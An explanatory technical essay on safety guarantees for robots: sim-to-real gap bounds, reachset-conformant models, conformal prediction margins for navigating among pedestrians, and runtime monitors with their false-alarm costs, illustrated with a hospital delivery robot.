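The hardware results are consistent with a 99 per cent success rate, but there were too few runs to establish it. If a robot succeeds with probability p, it succeeds N times in a row with probability p^N. At 95 per cent confidence, 40 successes in 40 runs support only a success rate of at least about 93 per cent, and 10 in 10 support at least about 74 per cent. Any higher figure depends on the argument from the simulation.

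That argument is weaker for a whole run, because the bound on the gap covers a single step and a run has 200. If errors at different steps were independent, all 200 would stay within a 99.5 per cent bound in only about 37 per cent of runs. An error slightly above the bound need not cause a crash, but the guarantee would no longer apply to that run. To cover all 200 steps with 99 per cent probability, without assuming independence, the group would have needed about 60,000 samples instead of 600.

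Random disturbances are also a mild test because real errors often persist, as when a worn wheel makes a robot pull to the left at every step. Without correction from the controller, 200 errors of size Λ in the same direction add up to 200Λ, whereas 200 independent errors spread evenly between −Λ and Λ typically add up to about 8Λ. The enlarged model allows the steady drift, but a simulation that draws its disturbances at random will almost never produce it.

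The figure of 0.198 is also crude, because it combines position errors in metres with heading errors in radians. The wheeled robots travel at 0.2 m/s at most, or less than 7 mm in one step of a thirtieth of a second, so the figure presumably comes mostly from heading errors. But if both units count equally, as the definition implies, the enlarged model also allows the robot to jump sideways by almost 20 cm in one step. A controller that can cope with such jumps will keep further from obstacles than it needs to.

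### Gaps that depend on what the machine is doing

A gap function avoids using the same worst case everywhere. It gives each part of the machine's state its own bound, which can change with the state x and the command u:

|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

Here fᵢ is the simple model's prediction for the i-th part of the state (such as the heading), f̂ᵢ is the value in a more accurate system, and γᵢ is the gap function. The delivery robot might have a small gap when it drives straight and a larger one when it turns fast with a full load. Its controller would then need extra safety margin only for those turns.

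Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network for γ, so they don't have to guess the function's shape in advance. They compare the simple model with a detailed simulator at a grid of states and commands. They then bound the error between grid points using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the error can change. For example, if the error is 3 cm at one grid point and can change by at most 1 cm for each centimetre travelled, it cannot exceed 4 cm at a point 1 cm away.

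If the constants for the error are correct, the bound holds at every state, not just with high probability. But Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate these constants from a finite data set, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. On a real floor, the error can also jump, for example at the edge of a wet patch, and then no finite constant is correct.

The allowance for points between the samples can be large. In the paper's example of a robot that can drive in any direction, the network's bound reaches 0.11 m along one axis, and the allowance adds roughly another 0.2 m, based on the paper's figures. The total is about as far as the robot can move along that axis in one time step. A finer grid would reduce the allowance, but collecting the data and training the networks already took about a day and a half.

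In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) address a failure of their earlier method, which assumed that the simulator always gives the same result for the same command. The controller they had designed for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point in a simulator with random variation. For the new method, they ran the simulator 1,000 times at each sampled state and command, and bounded the difference between the average outcome and a simple model's prediction. A controller designed with this bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

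That is a clear improvement, and 1,000 successes support a collision rate below 0.3 per cent from that starting point. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result because it covers only the average path. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path would still go safely down the middle.

Some of the printed figures also need checking. Sangeerth and colleagues state a guarantee of 95.95 per cent, but their formula gives about 57 per cent with the variance bounds and sample size they list. The gap for the robot's position is about 0.112 m and hardly changes with its state or command, so this example does not show the benefit of letting the gap vary. The gap is also 11 times the distance the robot can cover in one 0.01 s step. No controller could counteract a worst-case disturbance of that size, so at least one of the printed values is probably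 wrong.

Both papers compare a simple model with a detailed simulator, not a real robot, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. Akella and colleagues, by contrast, compared their model with hardware. A designer who uses a gap function from a simulator still has to measure the gap between the simulator and the real machine, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements with real-world data to future work.

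### Reachable sets over a whole manoeuvre

The hospital cannot work out where the robot could be when it stops from a bound on one-step errors alone. Engineers use the reachable set for this, which contains every state the robot could be in at a given time.

Suppose the delivery robot detects a person while travelling at 1.34 m/s, and its braking could be anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s². After one second it has travelled between 0.97 and 1.10 m, and by the time it stops it has travelled between 1.00 and 1.30 m. No reachable set extends past the 1.3 m line, so the robot always stops in time if its actual braking falls within the assumed range.

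The model's range has to include whatever the real robot does. Reachset conformance states this requirement precisely. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of commands, and Yₖ is the set of all outputs, such as measured positions, that are possible at time step k. A model is reachset-conformant if, for every test case and every time step,

Yₖ(real machine) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

If the model's reachable sets never touch the unsafe region, the machine's sets cannot touch it either, because they lie inside the model's sets. But a model with very large sets may touch the unsafe region when the machine never would, and the engineers would then slow the robot down unnecessarily. They therefore want the smallest sets that still contain the machine's behaviour.

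Reachset conformance is checked at each moment separately. Imagine a pendulum at rest that receives one small push to the left or right and then stays where it is. The reachable sets for the next two time steps each include both positions, so they also permit the pendulum to be on the left at one step and on the right at the next, which never happens. This does not matter for a rule such as "never enter this area". A rule that connects two moments, such as "once the robot has started to reverse, it does not move forward again", needs a stricter relation called trace conformance, in which the model can reproduce each measured sequence as a whole.

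### Finding the smallest sets that fit the data

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) presents ConfID, a method that finds these uncertainty sets from measurements. ConfID keeps the equations of the engineers' model unchanged and adds uncertainty at chosen places, such as the motor commands or the sensor readings. The unknowns are the sizes of these uncertainties, α.

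For each measurement, the method takes the difference between the measured output y and the model's prediction ŷ. It then requires that some combination β of the uncertainties, within their permitted sizes, explains the difference. In simplified form, the problem is to choose α ≥ 0 so as to

minimise c·α, subject to y − ŷ = Mβ and |β| ≤ α for every measurement

The matrix M describes how much each uncertainty moves the output, and the weights c describe how much each one enlarges the reachable sets. All of these expressions are linear, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of measurements.

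The delivery robot provides a small illustrative example. In one test stop, it is 2 cm further along than predicted after 0.4 s of braking, and 6 cm further after 0.8 s. The engineers allow two sources of error: weaker braking, with an unknown bound α₁, and a position sensor that is off by up to α₂. A braking error of α₁ moves the robot by ½α₁t² after time t, so the sizes have to satisfy

0.08α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.02 and 0.32α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.06

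If the engineers attributed all the error to the sensor, they would need α₂ = 6 cm, which makes the early reachable set three times as wide as necessary; attributing it all to the brakes would require α₁ = 0.25 m/s². The linear program finds the combination with the smallest total width, a braking error of about 0.17 m/s² and a sensor error of about 7 mm, which fits the measurements exactly at both times.

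Most machines do not follow linear equations, so ConfID uses a linear approximation of the model around each planned movement and then adds enough uncertainty to the original model to cover the approximation error. Lützow and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated drone under the strictest relation they study, which also requires the model to reproduce the machine's internal states. Without the correction, the share of new flights that the model could reproduce fell from about 90 to 70 per cent as they increased the disturbances. With it, the share stayed at about 96 per cent, but the sets were 7 to 30 per cent larger.

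### Why measurements can check conformance but not prove it

One measurement outside the model's reachable sets proves that the model is not conformant, but no number of measurements inside them can prove conformance, because the definition covers every possible test case and everything the machine could do in each one. ConfID guarantees that its model contains the data used to build it, but gives only a probability that the model will contain new data.

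If the method chooses d uncertainty sizes from n independent test cases, the model covers a new test case with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

There is also a version with a stated confidence. The probability that the model covers at least a share 1 − ε of new test cases is at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With d = 1, this becomes 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the formula for the worst of N tests. Each further uncertainty that the engineers let the data determine makes the bound weaker. If the delivery robot's model has three, they need 628 test stops instead of 299 to cover 99 per cent of new stops with 95 per cent confidence.

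Each test case here is a complete run, so the difficulty with the 200-step courses does not arise. If the engineers record whole stops, the probability applies to a whole stop, with all its steps.

Lützow and colleagues simulated a pendulum that was 5 per cent longer than its model, repeating the procedure 2,400 times with fresh data. The true coverage fell below the bound for 99 per cent confidence in only 5 cases, although up to 24 would have been consistent with that confidence level. On the simulated drone, they compared ConfID with two methods that set aside some data to adjust the size of the sets. ConfID's reachset-conformant models covered at least 90 per cent of new flights in all 50 repetitions, while the other methods fell below that level in up to 12 and 16 repetitions.

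The group also used recordings from a real industrial robot arm, a KUKA KR300. With 200 half-second extracts and seven uncertainties, the bound guarantees an average coverage of 96.5 per cent, and the results matched that level to within about one percentage point. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the new extracts came from the same 34 recorded movements as the ones used to build the model. The result is therefore little guide to how well the model would cover a different task. The group had also filtered rapid changes out of the signals, so the guarantee does not cover brief jolts that the filter removed.

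Friction changes very steeply as a joint passes through zero speed, and in some of the arm's models the correction for the linear approximation grew without limit there. This matters for any machine that has to stop. The delivery robot's wheels pass through the same region at the end of every stop, so its engineers might need a tighter correction for those speeds.

The most important limitation, which Lützow and colleagues state, is that the guarantee requires test data from the same distribution as later use, and so does not hold "under changed operating conditions". A model built from 628 stops on dry vinyl therefore has no guarantee on polish, however small its calculated ε.

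### One brake model for dry, wet and corroded discs

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), tries to include different conditions in a single model. The group ran eight tests of a car's front brake on a test bench, each simulating a stop from 100 km/h. The tests differed in the temperature of the brake, how the group had worn it in, and whether the disc was dry, wet or corroded.

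An ordinary model with one best value for each parameter fitted the eight tests poorly. When the group fitted it to six of them together, its mean squared error for brake pressure was nearly eight times that of the worst model fitted to a single test. A separate model for every combination of conditions would have meant building 96, even with a coarse division of temperatures. The group instead built one reachset-conformant model from the six tests, and its reachable sets also contained the measurements from the other two.

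That outcome is encouraging but weak as evidence. Both held-out tests used a dry disc at moderate temperature, while the six tests used to build the model included the wet and corroded discs. A harder test would have been to build the model from dry stops and see whether it covered a wet one. The statistical guarantee is also very weak, since six uncertainties and six test cases give an average coverage of at least 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. Lützow and colleagues accept that useful guarantees would need far more tests, and add that those tests would also have to vary the braking command, because all eight tests used the same one.

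Such a model can quickly go out of date when the software changes. The group then doubled a setting in the pressure controller, which made the brake respond faster, and recorded one more stop. Between 0.2 and 0.4 s, some of the new measurements fell outside the old reachable sets. The group updated the uncertainties without repeating the earlier tests. The bound on one pressure term rose from 1.30 to 1.71, and the bound on the torque measurement from 0.27 to 0.73.

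The method forces the updated sets to contain the new stop, so the stop is not an independent check on them. For changes that nobody has yet measured, Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging the uncertainties by a margin based on engineering judgement, but they say this carries no statistical guarantee. After a software update or a change of tyres, the delivery robot's engineers would have to choose between keeping the robot slow until they had repeated the braking tests and trusting an estimated margin.

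### Combining models of separate parts

A machine usually contains parts from several suppliers, and testing every combination takes a long time. Three parts with four versions each can make 64 different machines, but there are only 12 parts to test. Lützow and colleagues prove that if the model of each part is reachset-conformant, a model assembled from them is too. This holds for parts connected in a chain, side by side or in a feedback loop, if the feedback uses only earlier outputs.

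The brake is a chain in which a hydraulic unit produces pressure and the disc turns that pressure into braking torque. If the hydraulic model's set always contains the real pressure, and the disc model's set contains the real torque for any pressure the disc receives, then passing the whole set of pressures through the disc model gives a set that contains the real torque.

The combined sets are larger than necessary because the calculation allows for the worst cases in both parts happening at once, even if they never do. When the group joined a neural-network model of the hydraulic unit to a model of the disc, the combined model's predicted ranges contained the measurements, but the ranges for torque were wider than those from the disc model alone when it was given measured pressures.

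The statistical guarantee for a combined model depends on the total number of uncertainties in all its parts. The hydraulic model has 18 and the disc model has 3, and both were fitted to the same eight tests. The formula gives 1 − 21/(8 + 1), which is below zero, so the bound provides no guarantee. The logical result about combining conformant models still holds, but this experiment does not establish that the two models are conformant beyond the data used to build them.

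The guarantee carries over only if each part was also tested under conditions like those it will meet in the complete machine. A supplier may have tested a brake with gentle, regular commands, while the delivery robot's controller sends abrupt ones. The hospital's engineers would therefore need to know the commands, loads and temperatures each supplier used in its tests, as well as the resulting bounds.

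## How are limits set when other people and vehicles are hard to predict?

The delivery robot's speed limit for blind corners assumes that a person who steps out then stands still. But most people in a corridor keep walking, and their paths are harder to predict than the motion of a braking robot. Engineers therefore train a program on recordings of people walking to predict where each person will be over the next few seconds, and keep the robot away from those places. The predictions are often wrong, so the robot also needs a margin around each one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets this margin from the program's past errors.

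### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the hospital has recordings of 99 corridor encounters that the program was not trained on, and the engineers accept a probability δ of 0.05 that a person ends up outside the margin. The basic method, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. For each of the n = 99 encounters, predict the person's position one second ahead and record the distance between the prediction and where the person actually was.
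2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the engineers take the 95th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.40 m.
4. In use, treat the person as possibly being anywhere within 0.40 m of the predicted position, and keep the robot at least that far away, plus an allowance for the size of both bodies.

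If a new encounter resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so no larger than the margin. This holds however the program works and whatever the shape of the error distribution, although a program that predicts poorly gets a wide margin.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 encounters that the hospital might have recorded. About one set in 20 would give a margin that covers less than 91 per cent of later encounters. To be 95 per cent confident that the margin covers at least 95 per cent of later encounters, the same kind of confidence as in the braking tests, the engineers would have to use the 98th smallest error.

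### From a margin to a plan

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these margins into a model predictive controller, which plans a short sequence of movements, carries out only the first, and then plans again with fresh observations. Each plan has to stay outside the margin around every predicted position. The margins are usually wider for positions further in the future, because those predictions are less accurate.

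A plan covers many moments. If a margin has a 5 per cent chance of failing at each of ten moments, the chance that it fails at least once could be much higher. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide δ, the allowed probability of failure, by the number of moments. With ten moments and a δ of 5 per cent, each margin may fail with a probability of only 0.5 per cent, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 5 per cent.

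This requires more data. For 99 encounters, the rank is now ⌈100 × 0.995⌉ = 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the margin is infinite. The hospital needs at least 199 recordings, and with exactly 199, the margin for each moment is the largest error in the data. In general, covering T moments takes at least T/δ − 1 recordings. A robot that plans twice a second would need about 1.15 million recordings to cover an eight-hour shift this way, so the method is better suited to single encounters.

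Dividing δ is also more cautious than necessary because the errors tend to occur together. Someone who walks faster than predicted is usually ahead of their predicted position at every later step. Lindemann and colleagues tested their margins in ORCA, a crowd simulator, with three pedestrians, 20 time steps and 2,000 calibration recordings. The prediction errors stayed within the margins at every step in 99.6 per cent of new recordings (498 of 500), against a target of 95 per cent.

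Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, avoid the division. They scale each error by a typical error for that person and moment, and keep only the largest scaled error from each recording. That one number covers the whole plan, so 99 recordings would be enough for a finite margin at δ = 0.05.

Lindemann and colleagues also simulated a car at a junction with four pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 runs, which is consistent with the 5 per cent limit. But the controller was less strict than the theory requires. It could relax the distance rule when it found no permitted plan, and it used the smallest of the margins calibrated at different times. They also divided δ by 30, although each run had 60 planning steps. The result is therefore evidence about this controller but does not test the guarantee, which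 assumes that the controller can always find a plan that satisfies the full rule.

### When past encounters are a poor guide

The ranking argument holds only if the recorded encounters and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled all 100, nobody could tell from the data which one was new. Independent recordings from the same conditions meet this requirement.

Exchangeability fails when the setting changes. Suppose the hospital made its recordings on quiet mornings, and every prediction error doubles during visiting hours, when people stop to look for signs and walk around one another. If the error was 0.20 m or less in 70 per cent of the morning encounters, the 0.40 m margin covers only 70 per cent of encounters during visiting hours, although the robot's software still reports 95 per cent. The robot's ODD should therefore specify the conditions in which the hospital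 made the recordings and limit the robot to similar ones.

It also fails when people react to the robot. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's movements do not change how pedestrians behave, and suggest that this is roughly true of a car that drives conservatively. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the counterexample of a pedestrian who stops because a robot has come too close. In the hospital, recordings made before the robot arrived contain no such reactions. Later recordings show only how people reacted to the way the robot moved at the time, and a new margin makes it move differently.

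### Margins that adapt during use

Dixit and colleagues let the robot correct its margin as it goes. After each step, the robot checks whether the person was inside the margin, and updates the failure rate it uses in the rank formula:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the person was outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of the correction. A miss lowers δₜ, which widens the next margin, and each success raises δₜ slightly.

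Over a long run, the average coverage approaches 1 − δ however people behave, so this method does not need exchangeability. But it gives no guarantee for any particular moment. A robot could meet a 95 per cent target even if its margins held for the 57 quietest minutes of every hour and failed throughout the three busiest. The guarantee also covers only predictions one step ahead, although the robot plans further ahead.

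The margin can also become infinite. Suppose δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, and the robot applies the rank formula to its 99 most recent errors. After one miss it uses the 97th smallest error, and after a second the 99th. After a third there is no larger error to use, so the robot must assume the person could be anywhere. Each success then raises δₜ by only 0.001, and the margin stays infinite for 17 steps.

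*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptive margins repeatedly became infinite when the pattern of errors shifted. These margins were compared with two rules that adjust the margin's size directly, in a simulated 10 m by 10 m space where eight pedestrians walked in various directions. With the adaptive margins, the robot reached its goal in time in only 20 per cent of runs and collided with someone in 10 per cent. With either of the other rules, it always reached its goal but collided in 20 per cent of runs.

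The new rules therefore got the robot moving again, but there is no evidence that they made it safer. In their main comparison, Guo and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of crowd pattern and size. If they did the same here, the difference in collisions is a single run. In the main comparison, their complete system, CoCoNav, collided in at most 10 per cent of trials for any combination and reached its goal in at least 80 per cent, but ten trials per combination are too few to establish a low collision rate. They also ran the system on a real four-legged robot, but their paper gives no success or collision figures for those runs.

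CoCoNav's guarantee is also weak over short periods. It limits the share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone to

δ + r_T + the share of steps with a lost person or no approved action

The last term is the share of steps at which the robot has lost track of somebody or finds no movement that passes its safety check, and the published tables do not include it. The allowance r_T shrinks as the number of steps T grows, but only about as fast as 1/log T. If the rule's tuning constant is 1 (an illustrative value), r_T is about 0.23 after 1,000 steps and 0.11 after a million, which is more than twice a δ of 0.05. The rule avoids most infinite margins by allowing many more misses before it sets one.

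### Margins that allow for a stated amount of change

Robust conformal prediction keeps the guarantee for each encounter by allowing in advance for a limited change in the errors. Suppose the hospital expects errors to be up to 0.10 m larger during visiting hours than in the morning, and another 2 per cent of encounters to differ in ways it cannot describe. The engineers can raise the required coverage from 95 to 97 per cent, take the 97th smallest of the 99 errors, and add 0.10 m. The 95 per cent guarantee then holds for any change within those limits.

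The weakness is that someone has to choose the limits, and recordings from quiet mornings do not show how different visiting hours will be. A generous allowance also widens the margin. If 5 per cent of encounters could differ in any way at all, the required coverage would be 100 per cent and the margin would be infinite.

Rahaman and colleagues try to make the allowance smaller by using information about the current setting. They assume that behaviour depends on something the robot can observe, such as how crowded the area is. They train a diffusion model, a type of program that generates artificial data, on examples from different settings. The robot observes the current crowding, generates matching examples with the model, and calculates its margin from them. It then adds a robust allowance for the difference between the generated examples and real behaviour.

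In the ORCA simulator, they report that their margins kept the required coverage under several kinds of change, while the original method of Lindemann and colleagues led to more safety violations. They also found that the robust allowance was still needed even when the generated data were close to the real data. But a simulator is a favourable test because the experimenters know which quantity they have changed. Visiting hours differ from mornings in crowding and also in how well people know the building, since visitors know it less well than staff do. A model that uses only crowding would miss this second difference, so the allowance would have to cover it.

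### When changing the margin changes behaviour

Interaction-aware methods deal with the fact that a new margin changes the behaviour the engineers used to calculate it. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem in teams of cooperating robots. They run a batch of missions with the current margin, rank the errors, and choose a new margin. They also use a sensitivity bound κ, which limits how much the errors can grow for each unit of change in the margin. For one type of robot, the new margin has to satisfy

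new margin ≥ ranked error + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Suppose the old margin is 1.0 m, the ranked error is 0.6 m and κ is 1. The engineers can reduce the margin to 0.8 m but not to 0.6 m, because the change could increase the errors by up to 0.2 m. They have to run another batch before reducing it further. With a κ of 10, each batch would move the margin only about a tenth of the way to the ranked error. If κ is 1 or more, the engineers can never use the rule to justify raising a margin that has proved too small, so they have to start with a wide margin that they already know to be safe.

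All the tests were simulations. In one, six drones carried a load together. Cherenson and Panagou derived κ for this test from the equations of the controller and the drones. The target was for the margins to cover the errors in 90 per cent of missions, and the final margins did so in 99.93 per cent for one type of drone and 96.11 per cent for the other. In another test, ground robots and drones moved in formation around obstacles. The full method kept coverage above 90 per cent. In a version that ignored the effect of changing the margins, coverage fell below 90 per cent and fewer robots avoided collisions.

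This is good evidence that the effect matters, but the method would be hard to apply to people. Engineers can work out κ for drones because they wrote the drones' software, but nobody can derive from equations how much a nurse's path will change when a robot keeps 20 cm further away. The hospital could try several margins and measure the reactions, but the largest change it observed would not be a proven bound, especially as staff change their habits over time. Cherenson and Panagou describe another approach, which repeats the calibration until the margin and the behaviour stabilise, but it does not guarantee coverage after each update.

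### The cost of wide margins

Wide margins can stop a robot from moving at all, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Suppose the hospital robot meets a person in a corridor 1.8 m wide, the narrowest its ODD permits, and each of them is 0.5 m wide. If the robot keeps close to one wall and the person walks towards it about 5 cm from the other, they will be about 0.75 m apart as they pass. A prediction margin of 0.40 m for one second ahead fits into this gap, but if the margin for three seconds ahead is 0.90 m, it does not fit, and the robot cannot yet plan to pass.

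When only one person is approaching, the robot can wait a moment and plan again once the person is closer and the margin is smaller. But in a steady stream of people, somebody is always three seconds away, so the robot may never find a permitted plan. Stopping is not always safe either, because people who have not noticed the robot can walk into it.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, by Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), measures this trade-off. Their controller uses a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the robot may approach a person as the distance between them shrinks. The required distance is 1 m. The calculation depends on predicting the person's movements and can be wrong, so the controller adds a margin. Conformal risk control sets this margin by limiting the average amount by which the errors exceed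 it, rather than how often they do.

The group compared a controller with no margin, one with a fixed margin, and an "online" one in which a neural network adjusts the margin to the situation. They simulated 100 head-on encounters with a person who passes on a random side, and 500 runs through crowds based on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Test and margin | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached goal |
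|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, none | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Head-on, fixed | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Head-on, online | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd, none | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, online | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

In the head-on test, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but only 14 per cent of robots reached their goal, which is too few for use in a hospital. In the crowd, the fixed margin led to more collisions and less progress than the online one. The simulated pedestrians came from recordings without robots, so they did not avoid the robot. A hesitant robot spends longer among them, which may explain the result.

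Gonzales and colleagues aimed for a safety probability of about 99 per cent, and their guarantee applies to each step of 0.1 s. The online version had violations in 15 per cent of head-on runs and 53.2 per cent of crowd runs, but these figures seem to count whole runs. As with the 200-step obstacle courses, small risks at each step add up. If the 80 steps of a head-on run were independent and each 99 per cent safe, only about 45 per cent of runs would have no violation. The results therefore do not disprove the guarantee for single steps, but a person in the corridor needs the robot to behave safely for the whole encounter.

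The published online controller also omits an allowance that the proof adds to the margin. For a failure probability of 1 per cent, the allowance is at least 1, which on its own would raise the required distance between a stationary robot and a stationary person from 1 m to about 1.4 m. The controller also uses a neural network's estimate of the margin, and the proof does not cover errors in that estimate. Correcting both problems would probably make the robot more cautious and lower the share of head-on runs in which it reaches its goal, which was 78 per cent.

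Planners can recover some of the lost progress by treating the margin as a strong preference while they search for a route, then checking the chosen route against the full margin. Guo and colleagues tested this with eight pedestrians. The robot took 28.8 s on average, and its closest distance to anyone was typically 0.56 m. Without the final check, it took 26.8 s and came within 0.52 m. A stricter planner, which imposed very high penalties for entering the margin, took 46.8 s and typically came no closer than 0.65 m. The check therefore added 4 cm of distance and 2 s, and the stricter planner added a further 9 cm and 18 s.

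The hospital could also reduce the errors by running the robot only at quiet times, when people's movements would be easier to predict. The same coverage would then need a smaller margin, but the ODD would be narrower and the robot would make no deliveries during visiting hours.

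## How does a system notice that its conditions no longer hold, and what does it do then?

A robot that may run only at quiet times needs a way to tell when the corridor has become busy. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a behaviour limit still hold. If they don't, the robot needs a response that is safe even when those assumptions are false.

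### Three kinds of check

The most direct check compares measured conditions with the ODD. If the light in the corridor falls to 30 lux, below the permitted 50, the delivery robot detects an ODD exit from its sensor reading. But this check covers only what somebody measures. On a freshly polished floor, all the robot's own readings are normal, and the maintenance team may not have measured the grip yet.

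The robot can detect the polish by comparing recent outcomes with predictions. If it slows at only 0.6 m/s² when its model allows nothing below 1.0, something is wrong, even if the cause is unknown. But the robot has to brake first. If it has been rolling at a steady speed, it has no recent evidence about the floor, and its first hard stop on the polish may be to avoid a person. Gentle braking would not reveal the problem, because a floor that limits braking to 0.6 m/s² can still provide the 0.3 that a gentle stop needs. To test the floor, the robot would have to brake hard from time to time in an empty part of the corridor.

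A check for unfamiliar inputs compares new data, such as camera images, with the data used to train the robot's software. It can detect a smear on the lens before the software makes a mistake. But it misses errors on familiar images, such as when the software overlooks a nurse in the usual uniform and light.

Unfamiliar inputs can occur inside or outside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A European sign that the developers forgot to include in the training images would be inside the ODD but just as unfamiliar to the software.

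Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves neural networks. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes them from its method because they would need their own training, assurance and ODD.

### How much do monitors catch?

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the operational design domain (ODD). Another compared simple properties of each image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. A third looked for unusual values inside the network as it processed the image. None of them compared the network's predictions with later outcomes.

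The network made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images with errors, leaving undetected errors in 10.5 per cent of all images. But they also rejected 31.1 per cent of all images even though the network had handled them correctly.

The monitors did only slightly better than random rejection. They rejected 40.8 per cent of all images and caught 48 per cent of the errors, while rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 41 per cent. Among the images that passed, the error rate was still 17.7 per cent. The monitor of the network's internal values did best relative to the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as rejecting the same number at random would have.

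When Dario and colleagues degraded the images with even mild random noise, the monitor of image properties rejected almost all of them, including the 68 per cent that the network could still handle. With a moderate "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, but this monitor caught fewer than one in six of the errors. The ODD required clear weather, but the ODD monitor had no weather data and could not detect simulated fog. An aircraft could therefore leave its written ODD without triggering an alarm. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems.

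### A failure detector for two-armed robots

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The detector uses a world model, a program that predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will record next. The group trained and validated the model on 83 runs, all of them normal. The detector raises an alarm if the model's uncertainty about its predictions exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction.

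The detector correctly classified 95.1 per cent of failed runs and 87.9 per cent of normal ones, averaged over 32 random splits of the data. Another version, which compared the predictions with what actually happened, detected only 87.5 per cent of failures. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can be right by chance even in an unfamiliar situation, so a small prediction error is weaker evidence than low uncertainty that nothing is wrong.

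This is promising, but the test set contained only nine failed runs and seven normal ones, and the main type of failure was a dropped cable. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the results do not show how well the detector would work on a robot that chooses its own movements. The detector also classified whole runs, so the results do not show how early it would raise an alarm, although in one published example the uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell.

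The false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice. The detector raised an alarm in about 12 per cent of normal runs. Each run lasted between 18 seconds and three minutes, so continuous work would produce between 2 and 24 false alarms an hour. Because the group calibrated the threshold on seven normal runs, it could not have guaranteed a rate below one false alarm in eight runs.

### False alarms and the cost of filtering them

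A monitor that runs often will raise many false alarms even if its error rate is very low. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor makes ten checks a second, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm. In an hour it makes 36,000 checks and raises about 36 false alarms, which adds up to 288 in an eight-hour shift. Staff would soon learn to ignore them. For the monitor to average one false alarm per shift, the chance per check would have to be about 0.00035 per cent.

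Engineers can instead filter the alarms, for example by having the robot respond only after three positive checks in a row. If errors at different checks were independent, this would cut the expected number of false alarms from 36 an hour to about one in three years of continuous use. But false readings tend to cluster. Sunlight on a sensor, for example, may last for a second or more and cause several in a row. If the 36 false readings came in three bursts of 12, the robot would still have three false alarms an hour.

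Filtering also delays the response to real problems. A monitor that detects a fault at every check needs another 0.2 s to confirm it, and at 1.0 m/s the robot travels 20 cm in that time. If the monitor detects the fault in only half its checks, it needs 14 checks on average to get three detections in a row, which takes about 1.4 s.

The calculation of the behaviour limit has to include the delay. Applying the three-check filter to the robot's detection of people would raise its reaction time from 0.3 to 0.5 s. With braking of 1.0 m/s², the speed limit at a blind corner would then fall from 1.34 to about 1.19 m/s. Ward and colleagues smooth their detector's scores over the latest 50 samples, giving the newest the most weight. At ten samples a second, that window would cover five seconds.

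A reading that stays close to a boundary causes another kind of nuisance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that is outside its ODD when the delay on its data connection exceeds 250 ms. If the delay stays around that value, the vehicle could leave and re-enter its ODD many times in a minute. A common remedy is to use different thresholds for leaving and returning. For example, the delivery robot could slow down when the light falls below 100 lux and speed up only when it rises above 120 lux.

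### From a lower speed to a safe stop

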